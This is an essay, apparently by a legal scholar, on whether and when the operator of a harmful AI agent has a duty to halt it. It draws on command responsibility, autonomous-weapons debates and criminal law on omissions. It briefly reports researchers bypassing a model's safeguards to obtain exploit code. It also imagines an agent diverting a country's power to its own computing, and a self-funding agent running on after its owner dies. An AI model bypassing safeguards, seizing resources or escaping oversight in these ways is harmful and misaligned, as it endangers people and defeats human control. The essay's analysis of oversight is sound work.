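The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigated a case in which nobody had the chance to follow the proper order. A storm cut off a refinery's electricity, which also stopped steam production. The power returned after two hours, but the steam took another ten. In the meantime, tarry oil cooled and began to solidify in the pipe leading to a partly filled drum. The operators tried to inject steam into the drum by the normal route but couldn't.

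Such cases are not isolated. Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Releases Safety Digest on Startups and Shutdowns* (2018) cites a study of the refining industry in which half of process safety incidents happened during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. The figure combines shutdowns with startups, so it doesn't measure the danger of shutdowns alone. But half is a large share, given how little time plants spend on either.

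Most software agents control no pressurized equipment, but stopping them partway through a task can still leave work half done. If an engineer kills an agent while it is moving customer records between databases, some customers may end up in neither. An agent that runs a payroll may have paid only half the staff. A safe state is easy to describe for the payments agent. No money moves, and unpaid invoices wait in a queue for a person to review. For an agent that schedules hospital operations, a safe state requires an up-to-date list that nurses and surgeons can use without the agent.

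The operator needs to choose a safe state before launching the agent, because an engineer can't invent one in the middle of heavy losses. Improvised repairs can make matters worse, as they did at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. The mechanism that produces the safe state also needs protection. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software designed to reprogram the safety controllers. According to Perez, they discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

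### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small group of trusted organisations working on defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Anthropic withdrew both from everyone because the government's order to exclude foreign nationals took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The order called for a much narrower step, but to comply with it Anthropic had to take one close to the last in the table.

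The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to an Anthropic source cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Willison (2026), a software developer, was sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The last friendly reply came just before 9:58 p.m. Eastern time, followed a minute later by an error message recommending an older model, Opus 4.8.

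That fallback limited the damage, since Anthropic's other models kept working. Even so, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the blackout as "unprecedented and deeply jarring" for developers and early adopters. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product that served hundreds of millions of people. More than a hundred security experts and company leaders asked the government to lift the order, in a letter reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026). The head of one security firm told SC Media that people should assume attackers already have models almost as powerful, so the restriction would mostly weaken defenders. This harm is plausible but hard to measure, because nobody can count the flaws that defenders would have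 found in those weeks.

Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nearly three weeks after its withdrawal. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier was a far narrower measure than the withdrawal, though it also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming.

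Anthropic says the bypass was minor, but it had the most to lose from the order. It reports that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration, which is good evidence if correct. But the government did not publish its reasons, so outsiders can't fully compare the danger with the harm done by the stop. Anthropic also knew of no harmful result from the bypass, so the order did not halt an agent in the middle of doing harm. The episode is more useful as evidence about preparation. A company that can't separate one group of users from another, or one function from another, will have only a very broad stop available when it has to act quickly.

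### Halting on a suspicion

In the payments example so far, the engineer understands at 09:30 that the invoices are forged. Suppose instead that the alert leaves the engineer only 30% sure of fraud. Checking with the suppliers would take 15 minutes. The engineer can let the payments continue during the check, or halt them at once and resume them if the invoices prove genuine. A needless halt costs $5,000.

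If the engineer waits and the fraud is real, the forgers get 15 more minutes at $2,000 a minute, or $30,000. With a 30% chance of fraud, the expected cost of waiting is 0.3 × $30,000 = $9,000. A needless halt costs $5,000, and there is a 70% chance that halting at once is needless, so its expected cost is 0.7 × $5,000 = $3,500. The two minutes needed to cut the agent off apply either way, so they cancel out. Halting at once has a much lower expected cost, even though it will probably prove unnecessary.

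The two choices have the same expected cost when the probability of fraud, *p*, satisfies *p* × $30,000 = (1 − *p*) × $5,000. That gives *p* = 5,000 / 35,000, or one in seven. In general, the break-even probability is the cost of a needless halt divided by the sum of that cost and the loss that waiting would allow.

Now suppose a hospital uses one agent to pay suppliers, order medicines and schedule operations, and the only way to halt it stops all three. A needless halt postpones operations and costs $300,000.

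| | Payments company | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a needless halt | $5,000 | $300,000 |
| Loss during a 15-minute check, if the fraud is real | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Expected cost of waiting, at 30% | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Expected cost of halting at once, at 30% | $3,500 | $210,000 |
| Break-even probability | One in seven (about 14%) | About 91% |

The hospital should check first unless it is nearly certain. It might hesitate even after confirming the fraud, because the forgers would need 150 minutes to take $300,000. If the bank can freeze the account sooner, phoning the bank is better than stopping the whole system. But if the hospital had built a way to freeze payments alone, at a cost of $5,000, its break-even would also be one in seven. A narrow halt is valuable partly because it lets people act on much weaker evidence.

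The engineer at the payments company doesn't need to know the probability of fraud precisely, because halting is the right choice whether it is 20% or 60%. The engineer should check first if the evidence is very weak, such as a flag from a monitor that is right only about 8% of the time. Waiting for the 15-minute check then costs an expected $2,400, compared with $4,600 for halting. If the check took more than about 29 minutes, halting would be cheaper.

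These calculations add up everyone's losses, regardless of who bears them. The company bears most of the cost of a needless halt, but customers or suppliers may bear most of the harm from waiting, so a company that counted only its own losses would halt too late. The calculations also put a price on postponed operations, which treats injury to a patient as an ordinary financial loss. Finally, they assume that a halt works and that the engineer learns nothing until the fifteenth minute, although a phone call might settle the matter in three.

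The sum is not the legal test either. A 30% suspicion is not knowledge, so the Medina standard does not yet require a halt, even if halting would be sensible. Once the engineer knows, the sum can help show that one step was more reasonable than another, but it can't justify letting the harm continue merely because stopping it is expensive. The *Bemba* majority allowed commanders to weigh the drawbacks of different measures when deciding which to take, while "bearing in mind their overall responsibility to prevent and repress crimes".

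### Needless halts and wrongful ones

An engineer who halts payments whenever the chance of fraud is 30% will be wrong seven times out of ten. Those seven halts are needless but not wrongful, because the engineer had a good reason for each. London's railway byelaws draw about the right distinction. They make it an offence to activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause", so they punish pranksters but not passengers who make an honest mistake.

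When anyone can press a stop button, it may be impossible to tell afterwards who was at fault. In *Holzhauer v. Saks* (1997), a man was hurt when a department store's escalator stopped abruptly. Maryland's highest court refused to infer from the stop alone that the store had been careless, because any shopper could have pressed the button. A company that runs AI agents can avoid this problem by recording who ordered each halt and why.

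Protecting people who halt needlessly probably won't lead to constant interruptions, because experience in aviation suggests that failing to halt is the more common error. Pilots who are coming in to land too fast or out of position are supposed to abandon the landing and go around. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation study in which they did so in only about 3% of unstable approaches, even though they had the training, the controls and a clear rule. An engineer with a vaguer rule and an impatient manager will probably be at least as reluctant to halt an agent, and a reprimand for one needless halt would make the next necessary one less likely.

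### After the halt

Cutting off an agent doesn't cancel what it has already started. Scheduled tasks may remain, as may instructions that other systems are still carrying out, and Perez argues that a clean stop requires closing each of these in turn. Suppose the payments agent had also told the bank to make twenty payments of $2,000 at noon. Revoking its access at 10:00 would leave those instructions in place, and unless someone canceled the payments, another $40,000 would go to the forgers.

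The duty to halt includes containing harm of this kind. Howard's instruction covered crimes that troops were "about to" commit as well as those in progress, and the noon payments are equivalent to crimes about to be committed. The engineer knows about the fraud and has two hours to act.

Restarting is a separate danger. CSB's *Safety Digest* on startups and shutdowns, which covers a 2008 explosion that killed two people at a West Virginia pesticide plant, recommends written procedures for starting up after an emergency shutdown and a thorough safety review beforehand. An operator that restores a halted agent without finding out what went wrong may let the harm resume, this time knowing what the agent can do. Anthropic brought back its withdrawn models in stages, after adding the new classifier and letting government researchers test it.

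Whether the operator must also warn people depends on what a warning can still prevent. If the agent has emailed customers false bank details and some will pay that afternoon, telling them is the only way to stop the harm, so a warning is as necessary as cancelling the credential. If the forgers are also sending invoices to other companies, the agent isn't causing that harm, and the operator resembles Bachar's informed bystander, whom the law does not generally require to speak.

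The Medina standard doesn't require repair, because it doesn't cover crimes that are already over. The Rome Statute goes somewhat further. Under it, a commander who can no longer prevent a crime may have to punish it or report it to the authorities, and the judges in *Bemba* disagreed about whether Bemba had done so. But a duty to report doesn't include a duty to compensate anyone, so an operator's obligation to repay stolen money or reconstruct deleted files has to come from a contract or the ordinary law of damages.

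Containment and repair are hard to separate when the damage keeps growing after the agent has stopped. Perez imagines an agent that controls a country's energy supply and diverts power to its own computing, which shuts down the desalination plants that provide most of the drinking water. Halting the agent doesn't restart the plants, which take several days to regain their capacity. Unlike the loss from a theft, the danger to people without water grows every hour, so in this case restoring the supply is part of stopping the harm.

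## How far an AI agent resembles a soldier under command

Colonel Howard wrote the Medina standard for a captain with soldiers under him. Anyone who wants to apply it to the operator of an AI agent has to argue that the two situations are alike where it matters. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A commander has authority over the people doing harm.
2. Those people are committing crimes.
3. The commander knows it.
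4. The commander can stop them.
5. If the commander does nothing, more people will suffer.
6. An operator whose agent is doing harm stands in the same position.
7. So the operator has the same duty to intervene.

The first five steps describe Medina as the prosecution saw him, and most of the difficulty is in the sixth. The analogy can hold despite many differences between an agent and a soldier, as long as they have nothing to do with why the commander has a duty. Knowledge and ability carry over fairly well, because an engineer can know what an agent is doing and can often stop it, though in a company the person who knows and the person who can stop it may be different. If no one stops the agent, further harm usually follows, at least when it is repeating the same action. Authority and crime are harder to carry over, because an agent has no rank and can't be guilty of anything.

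### The debate over autonomous weapons

Military lawyers have argued about a similar question for over a decade. An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target on its own. If it kills civilians whom nobody meant to attack, there may be nobody to convict. Some lawyers have therefore proposed treating the weapon as a subordinate and its commander as a superior who failed to control it.

Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, defend applying this proposal to software that attacks computer networks. Their example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed uranium centrifuges at the Natanz plant in Iran. It searched for a particular make of industrial controller, made the centrifuges spin too fast and sent staff false readings. The plant had no internet connection, so the people who released the worm couldn't contact it once it was inside.

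Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, rejects the proposal to treat a weapon as a subordinate. Jenks and Roff (2022), in *AI Enabled Weapons*, think the theory of command responsibility "will need to shift" because AI-enabled weapons will challenge commanders in ways that earlier "smart" weapons did not. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, would make states, rather than commanders, mainly responsible for the damage.

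Governments have not settled the matter. Talks in Geneva ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and 128 countries will continue talking until 2028. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, blames Russia for the outcome, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both Russia and the United States.

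### Authority over software

The trial judges in *Bemba* listed ten signs that a commander has effective control. They include the power to give orders and see that troops follow them, to send troops into battle and withdraw them, to replace or discipline them, and to control money and weapons. Buchan and Tsagourias think most of these signs fit an autonomous cyber weapon. Many also fit the payments agent, since the company can instruct it, check its work, replace it and cut off its money. They regard such software as a subordinate because it works within an organised system of orders, supervision and correction, even though the commander controls it by technical rather than personal means.

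Spadaro replies that the signs that apply would apply to any weapon. An army can also replace a howitzer or restrict where it fires, but that doesn't make the howitzer a subordinate. Other signs, such as the power to promote soldiers or the commander's standing as a symbol of the movement's ideology, make sense only for people. Military training assumes that soldiers have common sense and a basic morality, and commanders delegate authority to people who can answer for how they use it.

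As an account of existing law, this is the stronger position. The Rome Statute refers to "forces" and "subordinates", and courts should be slow to broaden the meaning of words when people can be imprisoned under them. But authority matters to the duty because it distinguishes the commander from everyone else who might have intervened and gives him a means of intervening. The operator is distinguished by other facts, since it chose to start the agent, gave it access to the account and profits from its work. Its connection to the harm is in some ways closer than a captain's, because a captain commands whichever soldiers the army sends him, and they have wills of their own.

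The operator therefore has a duty to act even though it lacks rank. Medina had to act because he commanded people, whereas the operator has to act because it started something dangerous and still controls it.

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) takes the military comparison further. It describes machines as team members that act within the limits of a commander's intent, and it relies on the team's controls and norms for accountability. It contrasts this with "meaningful human control", which concentrates on whether an individual can understand, override or terminate a system. Control is the more useful idea for a duty to halt, because the duty achieves little unless a particular person can carry it out.

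Buchan and Tsagourias also say that a weapon that processes an order in an unexpected way is still acting within the framework of command, but that if it goes "rogue" and pursues a goal outside that framework, the commander lacks effective control and command responsibility can't arise. That distinction is the wrong one for a duty to halt, because an agent pursuing a goal that nobody gave it may still depend on a credential that an engineer can cancel in two minutes. Excusing the operator because the agent had gone rogue would remove the duty in some of the cases where a halt is most urgent.

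The companies behind an agent deal with each other through contracts and have no chain of command. In an army, each officer can order those below to stop. The developer of the payments agent has no such power over the payments company. It may have a contractual right to suspend the service, but that right doesn't oblige it to act. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a weapon's programmers count as commanders only in exceptional cases, when they share control of the operation itself, and that developers and manufacturers don't count as commanders. On that reasoning, the analogy fits the operator much better than the developer. A developer that knows of the harm and can end it may still have a duty to do so, but that duty would need a different basis.

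### A crime without a criminal

Human Rights Watch (2015) argues that a robot can't have the guilty mind needed to commit a crime, so command responsibility "would never be available" for a fully autonomous weapon. Spadaro agrees that a guilty mind is necessary. A superior's guilt derives from a subordinate's crime, so the subordinate must have committed a complete crime.

The problem is worse for business agents, because much of the harm they do would not be criminal even if a person did it. A clerk who pays forged invoices in good faith commits no offence. The forger in the payments example is a criminal, but isn't the company's subordinate.

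Buchan and Tsagourias reply that a wrongful act is enough. They point out that a commander has to intervene before a crime is complete, and often without knowing which soldiers are responsible, so nobody can have established what was in a soldier's mind. They also give the example of a soldier with a mental impairment who kills civilians. The soldier may not be guilty of a crime, but the commander is still responsible for failing to stop the killing. The commander would not be responsible if the soldier had killed in self-defence, because the killing would not have been wrongful.

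Spadaro answers that such impairments are exceptional, whereas a machine can never have a guilty mind. That is true, but it doesn't explain why a commander should be allowed to ignore the machine. If a captain saw a psychotic soldier shooting villagers, it would be bizarre if he were allowed to stand by because a psychiatrist might later find the soldier not responsible. It would be just as bizarre if such cases were common.

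Spadaro's point has more force against convicting the captain of the soldier's crime than against convicting him of his own failure. On one view, a superior shares in what his subordinate did, so the subordinate must have committed a crime. On the other, the superior is liable for his own failure, and a wrongful harm and a duty to prevent it could be enough. The Yugoslavia tribunal took the second view in the case of Sefer Halilović, a Bosnian army commander, holding that a commander is responsible "not as though he had committed the crime himself". The wording of the Rome Statute favours the first, as Buchan and Tsagourias acknowledge.

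The manslaughter charge against Medina is closer to the second view, because it depended on his own negligence and not on the conviction of any particular soldier. But Howard also required the killings to be unlawful, and the standard can't work for software unless something replaces that element.

A reasonable replacement is harm that the operator would have no right to inflict deliberately. This covers an agent that drains customers' accounts or deletes another company's files. It leaves out an agent that takes business from a rival by offering lower prices, which hurts the rival but wrongs nobody. It also leaves out an agent that wastes only its owner's money, so the payments company may lose its own $120,000 but not money it holds for other people.

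With this change, the agent's lack of a guilty mind matters much less. The agent has none at 09:00 or 09:30, but by 09:30 an engineer knows about the payments. If the engineer has the authority to stop them and does nothing, liability can depend on the engineer's state of mind instead of the agent's.

This reasoning doesn't require software to have a guilty mind or a weapon to perform an "act" in the legal sense. Buchan and Tsagourias explore the first possibility, noting that the Rome Statute defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance exists or that a result will follow in the ordinary course of events. A weapon's program can register that its target will be destroyed. They prefer their other argument, which is sensible, because a thermostat can also register that a room will get warmer, and that doesn't make it blameworthy. Gaeta examines the second possibility in *Who Acts When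 Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, but a duty to halt doesn't depend on whether the weapon acts, just as the person in charge of floodgates has to close them even though a flood doesn't act.

Spadaro also offers a more literal way to apply the military rules, in which the weapon remains a weapon, its human operator is the subordinate, and the operator's officer is the superior. The first time the weapon malfunctions and kills civilians, perhaps nobody is guilty, since nobody expected it. After that, both the operator and the officer are on notice that the weapon is faulty. If the operator knowingly uses it again, the officer may be liable for failing to prevent it, and may have to go as far as "ordering the standing down of the system", a phrase Spadaro takes from McFarland, another scholar of autonomous weapons.

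In the payments company, this would make the manager the captain, the engineer the soldier and the agent a rifle. One of the firmest critics of the analogy thus arrives at a duty to halt without relying on it. This argument covers fewer cases, though, because it requires someone under the manager's authority to be committing a crime, and an engineer who leaves the agent running because they can't decide what to do may not be committing one.

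### The duty to punish

A commander's duty to punish crimes has no obvious counterpart for an operator, who can't court-martial an agent. The law defines effective control as the practical ability to carry out a superior's duties. Spadaro argues that if nobody can punish a machine, its commander can't carry out all of those duties and so lacks effective control, which means the doctrine of command responsibility never applies.

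Buchan and Tsagourias avoid the problem by reading "repress" in the Rome Statute broadly. The judges at Bemba's trial defined it with ordinary verbs such as "put down", "subdue" and "restrain". A commander can restrain a cyber weapon by rewriting its code, switching it off or removing it from the field until it is safe.

That is a fair reading of "repress", but it doesn't make a software repair a punishment. Spadaro lists the usual aims of punishment as retribution, incapacitation, deterrence and rehabilitation, and doubts that deactivating a weapon serves any of them. This seems too strong, since switching a weapon off incapacitates it. Still, deleting a program isn't retribution, and deleting one agent doesn't deter others.

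The objection matters little here because the Medina standard never included the duty to punish. If anything, stopping an agent is more important because it can't be punished. A captain can hope that the prospect of a trial will restrain his men when he isn't there, but an operator has only the technical limits on the agent and the ability to halt it.

The same disagreement affects people who take over after something has gone wrong. International courts have generally refused to hold a new commander responsible for crimes that his troops committed under the previous one. Buchan and Tsagourias would change this for cyber weapons by requiring a new commander who learns of past crimes to reassess, reprogram or retire the weapon. A duty to halt doesn't need this change when the harm is still going on. Suppose the engineer at the payments company goes off shift at 09:45 and tells a replacement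 everything. The replacement isn't responsible for what has already happened, but could end the payments by 09:47 and save $26,000.

### Speed and numbers

A cyber weapon may choose and attack a target in nanoseconds, far faster than a soldier can aim and fire. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that a commander may then have no chance to react, even if the weapon sends a report first. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that the doctrine of command responsibility worsens the lack of accountability instead of fixing it, because an autonomous system may produce no information that would put a commander on notice before the harm occurs.

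They are right about harm that is over in an instant. If the payments agent had sent the whole $120,000 in a single second, a duty to halt would have saved none of it, and any complaint would have to be about how the company launched or supervised the agent. But harm can also build up over a series of fast actions. In the example, each forged payment goes through almost immediately, but the series lasts an hour. Speed reduces the number of cases in which the duty can do any good, and makes it more urgent in the rest.

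The number of agents complicates the comparison with a soldier, because a company can run a thousand copies of an agent as easily as one, and agents can start further agents. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent starts many smaller agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material to write the report. The user asked for nothing unlawful and knew nothing about the copying. The paper calls the difficulty of tracing anyone's fault through such a system an "accountability chasm".

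This makes it harder to find out what is happening, but not always harder to stop it. Medina's cease-fire order had to reach scattered soldiers, who then had to obey. If a thousand agents share one credential, cancelling it stops all of them from using the account. Agents are harder to stop when they have separate credentials that nobody has listed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that each new agent in a military system get its own credential, recorded under the agent that created it, with narrower permissions than that agent has. The main purpose is to trace every act back to a commander, even after the agent responsible no longer exists, but an engineer could also use the record to find what to switch off.

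Misconduct by one copy of an AI agent is also stronger evidence about the other copies than misconduct by one soldier is about his company. Most of Charlie Company took no part in the killing, so seeing one man murder a villager would not have shown that the others were doing the same. Copies of the same model with the same instructions are likely to make the same mistake. An engineer who finds one of them paying forged invoices has good reason to suspect the others, and perhaps to suspend them all while checking. The strength of that reason depends on the cause, since a forger may have deceived only the agent that received the forged invoices.

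### No soldiers to wrong and no battle to lose

The differences so far mostly weaken the analogy or don't affect it, but another makes the operator's duty stronger. A captain who orders a cease-fire may expose his own men to enemy fire or lose the battle, and if he relieves a lieutenant by mistake, he has wronged a person. Courts give commanders some latitude because of such dangers, as the appeal judges did in *Bemba*.

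An operator rarely has excuses of this kind. Suspending the payments agent endangers no comrades, and the agent has no career or reputation to damage. Even someone who thinks software might have interests can suspend an agent without deleting it. A halt burdens the people who depend on the agent's work, but at the payments company that burden is small. When stopping an agent does so little harm, less could justify waiting, so the "wrongfully" condition in Howard's test is easier to satisfy.

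The best objection is that the military duty is strict because the stakes are so high. The state gives an officer command of armed people and in return requires the officer to control them. Nobody has licensed the payments company to use force, and its agent is losing money, not killing villagers. This is a good reason not to copy the penalties but a weaker reason to reject the duty, since the law often requires simple precautions against purely financial harm. The duty to halt an agent may be easier to carry out than Medina's duty was, and breaching it may be much less serious.

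### Responsibility gaps

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap", which arises when "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them (quoted in Calderonio, 2025, *The Start Button Problem*). In Calderonio's survey of the debate since then, some scholars believe that such gaps exist, some think they exist but can be closed, and others deny that there are any.

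Calderonio imagines an automated car factory where a person presses the start button and the robots do the rest. One day a part is missing, and instead of stopping, the robots build a makeshift component and finish a car that nobody designed. Calderonio argues that the robots didn't decide anything, because they were only running a program that allowed them to adapt. But it may also be too much to blame the person who pressed the button for a result they could neither foresee nor control.

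In the story, the robots can't stop until they finish the car or fail. Much of the puzzle would disappear if the factory had a stop button and a supervisor who saw the makeshift part go in and knew it was dangerous. The supervisor could prevent what came next, and their responsibility wouldn't depend on having predicted what the robots would do.

Crootof makes a similar distinction for weapons. It is an easy case, which existing law can deal with, when a commander learns that an autonomous weapon is about to commit a war crime and does nothing. The hard case is when the weapon does something terrible but nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that deploying the weapon may have helped to cause deaths, but criminal responsibility also requires intent, knowledge or recklessness.

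Crootof's answer to the hard case is the "war tort", a serious violation of the law of war for which the state is responsible even if no individual is guilty. Industrial machinery similarly encouraged the growth of modern accident law. One of Crootof's examples is Henry Wirz's prison camp. If Wirz was doing his best with what he had, it was unjust to brand him a war criminal, and the Confederate states should have paid for the conditions. Malik and colleagues add that holding the state responsible requires no new theory of control. Under the rules on state responsibility, whatever a state's armed forces do is the state's own conduct, even when software carries it out.

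War torts complement a duty to halt more than they compete with it. In the payments example, any gap under an actual-knowledge test covers the first half-hour, when nobody knew of the harm and $60,000 was lost. A rule like Crootof's, applied to companies, could make the company pay for that loss without falsely claiming that anyone had behaved badly. For most of the next half-hour there is no gap, because someone knew of the harm and could have stopped it. Such a rule would also give the company a financial reason to halt the agent quickly, but the amount owed would be the only difference in how it treated a company that stopped within two minutes and one that watched for thirty.

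### Tool, employee or animal

The soldier is only one of the things to which people compare an AI agent, and the others suggest different views of halting.

If an AI agent is a tool, as Spadaro thinks an autonomous weapon is, there is no subordinate to restrain, only a person using a machine. It is then doubtful that leaving a harmful agent running is an omission, because an operator that keeps supplying it with money and computing power is arguably still acting, just as someone who keeps a foot on the accelerator is still driving. The tool view can therefore be harder on the operator than the military one. It fits best while the person is paying attention, and less well when the agent has been working alone all night on a plan it drew up itself. Mukherjee and Chang object that modern AI is neither a simple tool nor a legal person, although their own solution still involves looking for a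 human at fault behind the software.

Comparing the agent to an employee fits the way companies use it, since an employer gives instructions, checks the work and can suspend someone who does it badly. Kolt warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of managing people, may be less effective when an agent's decisions are hard to interpret and it works at great speed and scale. This is a reason to prefer a simple power to halt the agent over subtler forms of supervision. But the comparison mainly helps to decide who is liable, since an employer may be liable for an employee's wrongs however quickly it responds. It is less useful for deciding when the employer has to step in, and it is also imperfect because an agent, unlike an employee, cannot be sued.

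An animal is in some ways the closest match to an AI agent. It moves on its own and may surprise its owner, it has no guilty mind, and an injured person sues the owner or keeper, not the animal. If a man watches his dog attack a child and doesn't call it off, we blame him without asking whether the dog has committed a crime. The comparison preserves what seems right about the Medina standard, that a person who knows and is in charge has to intervene, without needing a guilty subordinate. It is poor in other respects, because an AI agent, unlike a dog, can follow written instructions, be copied a thousand times overnight, and be switched off by its developer from another country.

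All these comparisons assume that somebody is in charge. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, consider an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then does harm, there is no operator with a duty to halt it. They suggest borrowing from maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship when its owner is out of reach and sell it to pay a judgment. A court could similarly seize the agent's money or "arrest" its software. In practice, arresting the software would mean ordering someone who still has control, such as the company that rents out the servers, to switch the agent off.

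## Duties to stop a harm in ordinary criminal and civil law

Civilian law already requires some people to stop a harm, usually because they started it or took a job that involved preventing it, so an operator's duty to halt an AI agent doesn't have to rest on a comparison with soldiers. But Eckhardt, in his essay on My Lai, called the military "the only profession whose members can be criminally punished for inaction". If he were right, an engineer could not be criminally punished for watching an agent do damage without stopping it.

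### Gatekeepers, doctors and policemen

In 1902, long before My Lai, an English court convicted Philip Pittwood of manslaughter for failing to close the gate he kept at a railway crossing. He had gone to lunch and left it open, and a train hit a cart and killed a man. Pittwood's lawyer argued that he owed his duty to the railway company that paid him and not to the public, but the court convicted him anyway.

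John Adomako was the anaesthetist at an eye operation when the tube carrying the patient's oxygen came loose. An alarm sounded after about four and a half minutes. Adomako looked for the wrong fault, and the patient's heart stopped roughly nine minutes after the tube came loose. In 1994 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld his manslaughter conviction. His negligence was gross enough to be criminal even though he hadn't known about the loose tube.

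Criminal law also holds some people outside the military responsible for failing to stop another person's crime. In *R v Dytham* (1979), a constable on duty watched from about thirty yards away while a man was kicked to death outside a club, and then drove off. The courts convicted him of misconduct in public office. In *State v. Walden* (1982), North Carolina's highest court upheld a mother's conviction for an assault on her small son that another man had carried out, because she was there and did nothing to protect the child. These cases contradict a narrower claim that Eckhardt may have meant to make when he described a commander's guilt as "one step removed" because someone else commits the crime, namely that only soldiers answer for failing to stop other people.

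Eckhardt points out that an officer's duty and ability to intervene are "usually givens", which leaves knowledge to prove. Civilian courts, by contrast, often spend most of their effort on whether there was a duty at all. The duty of the engineer at the payments company comes from a job that includes answering alerts, much as Pittwood's came from a job that included closing the gate. The company's duty needs another source, and the most promising one is that it started the agent.

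### Miller's mattress

In August 1980 James Miller was squatting in a house in Birmingham. He lay down on a mattress with a lit cigarette, fell asleep, and woke to find the mattress smouldering. He moved to the next room and went back to sleep. The house caught fire, causing about £800 in damage.

In *R v Miller* (1983), the House of Lords unanimously rejected the defence of a man charged with arson, who had started a fire in his sleep and did nothing about it when he woke. Miller argued that he had no guilty mind when he started the fire and committed no guilty act after he woke. Lord Diplock saw no reason to exempt a person from criminal liability for failing to "counteract a danger that one has oneself created", provided that the person has the state of mind the offence requires at the time of that failure. If Miller couldn't fight the fire himself, calling the fire brigade would have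 been enough.

This duty fits an operator better than Medina's case does. The company launches an agent that works properly, the agent later goes wrong, and the company finds out while it can still act. Nobody needs to show that the agent is a subordinate or has committed a crime, since the duty also applies to a mattress, which can't commit crimes. The duty also requires roughly the right action, because an operator that can't stop the payments itself has to call the bank.

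American courts are less uniform, but some have taken the same approach. In 1999 two homeless people accidentally knocked over a candle in a vacant warehouse in Worcester, Massachusetts, and left without reporting the fire, which killed six firefighters. In *Commonwealth v. Levesque* (2002), the state's highest court reinstated manslaughter charges against the pair, reasoning that people who create a life-threatening risk must take reasonable steps to reduce it.

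*Miller* has limits that matter for software, because breaching a duty to act isn't a crime in itself. The prosecution still needs an offence that covers the harm. Miller could be convicted of arson because his fire damaged a house. An engineer who delays while a forger takes money hasn't stolen from or defrauded anyone, and no obvious offence fits. In England, deleting files is criminal damage only if it impairs the physical condition of the computer or storage device.

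The person who knows about the danger may also not have created it. The company launched the payments agent, but the engineer on call may have had no part in that. *R v Evans* (2009) extended the rule somewhat. Gemma Evans had obtained heroin for her half-sister, who injected it and overdosed, and Evans stayed with her without calling for help. The Court of Appeal held that someone who has contributed to a situation normally has a duty to act once they know, or ought to know, that it has become life-threatening. A developer or an engineer could contribute to such a situation, but the case is about manslaughter and doesn't establish a duty to act when an agent is only losing money.

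*Miller* was decided when English law treated a person as reckless for giving no thought to an obvious risk. The House of Lords changed this in *R v G* in 2003, and prosecutors in criminal damage cases now have to prove that the defendant was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably. The Medina standard demands a little more knowledge than this. An engineer who is 30% sure that an agent is about to burn out a factory's machinery is aware of a risk but doesn't know that the damage will happen.

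### Is leaving an agent running an omission?

In 1967 Vincent Fagan drove his car onto a London policeman's foot while parking. The constable told him to move the car. Fagan swore at him, told him he could wait, and delayed before reversing. The court that heard the evidence wasn't sure that Fagan had driven onto the foot deliberately, and leaving the car there looks like an omission, which can't amount to an assault.

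In *Fagan v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1969), two of the three appeal judges upheld the conviction. They agreed that an omission could not be an assault, but they treated driving onto the foot and remaining there as a single continuing act, so it was enough for Fagan to form the intention partway through. They added that a later intention can't turn a completed act into a crime. Justice Bridge dissented because, in his view, Fagan had done nothing after the wheel came to rest.

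An agent that is still paying invoices is a stronger case of a continuing act than a parked car, because the company keeps supplying it with invoices and access to the money. Under the majority's reasoning, the company is making payments for the whole hour and learns what they are at 09:30. Under Bridge's reasoning, the company acted only when it started the agent.

Medical law gives the majority's view some support. In *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993), Lord Goff treated stopping life support as an omission by the doctor, even if the doctor has to flick a switch to do it. That makes sense only if keeping the machine on counts as something the doctor is doing. By the same logic, a company that leaves its agent on is still doing something to the people the agent affects.

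This reasoning may be too broad, since it treats every standing arrangement as a continuous act. It implies that the transit authority was acting on Steven McCluskey for as long as the escalator at Davis station ran, which isn't absurd, because running the escalator was the authority's business. It also explains quite well why the authority's position differed from that of the riders who walked past. The reasoning is much less convincing for an engineer who didn't launch the agent and whose only connection to it is a password. Leaving the agent running is probably best seen as an act by the company and an omission by the engineer.

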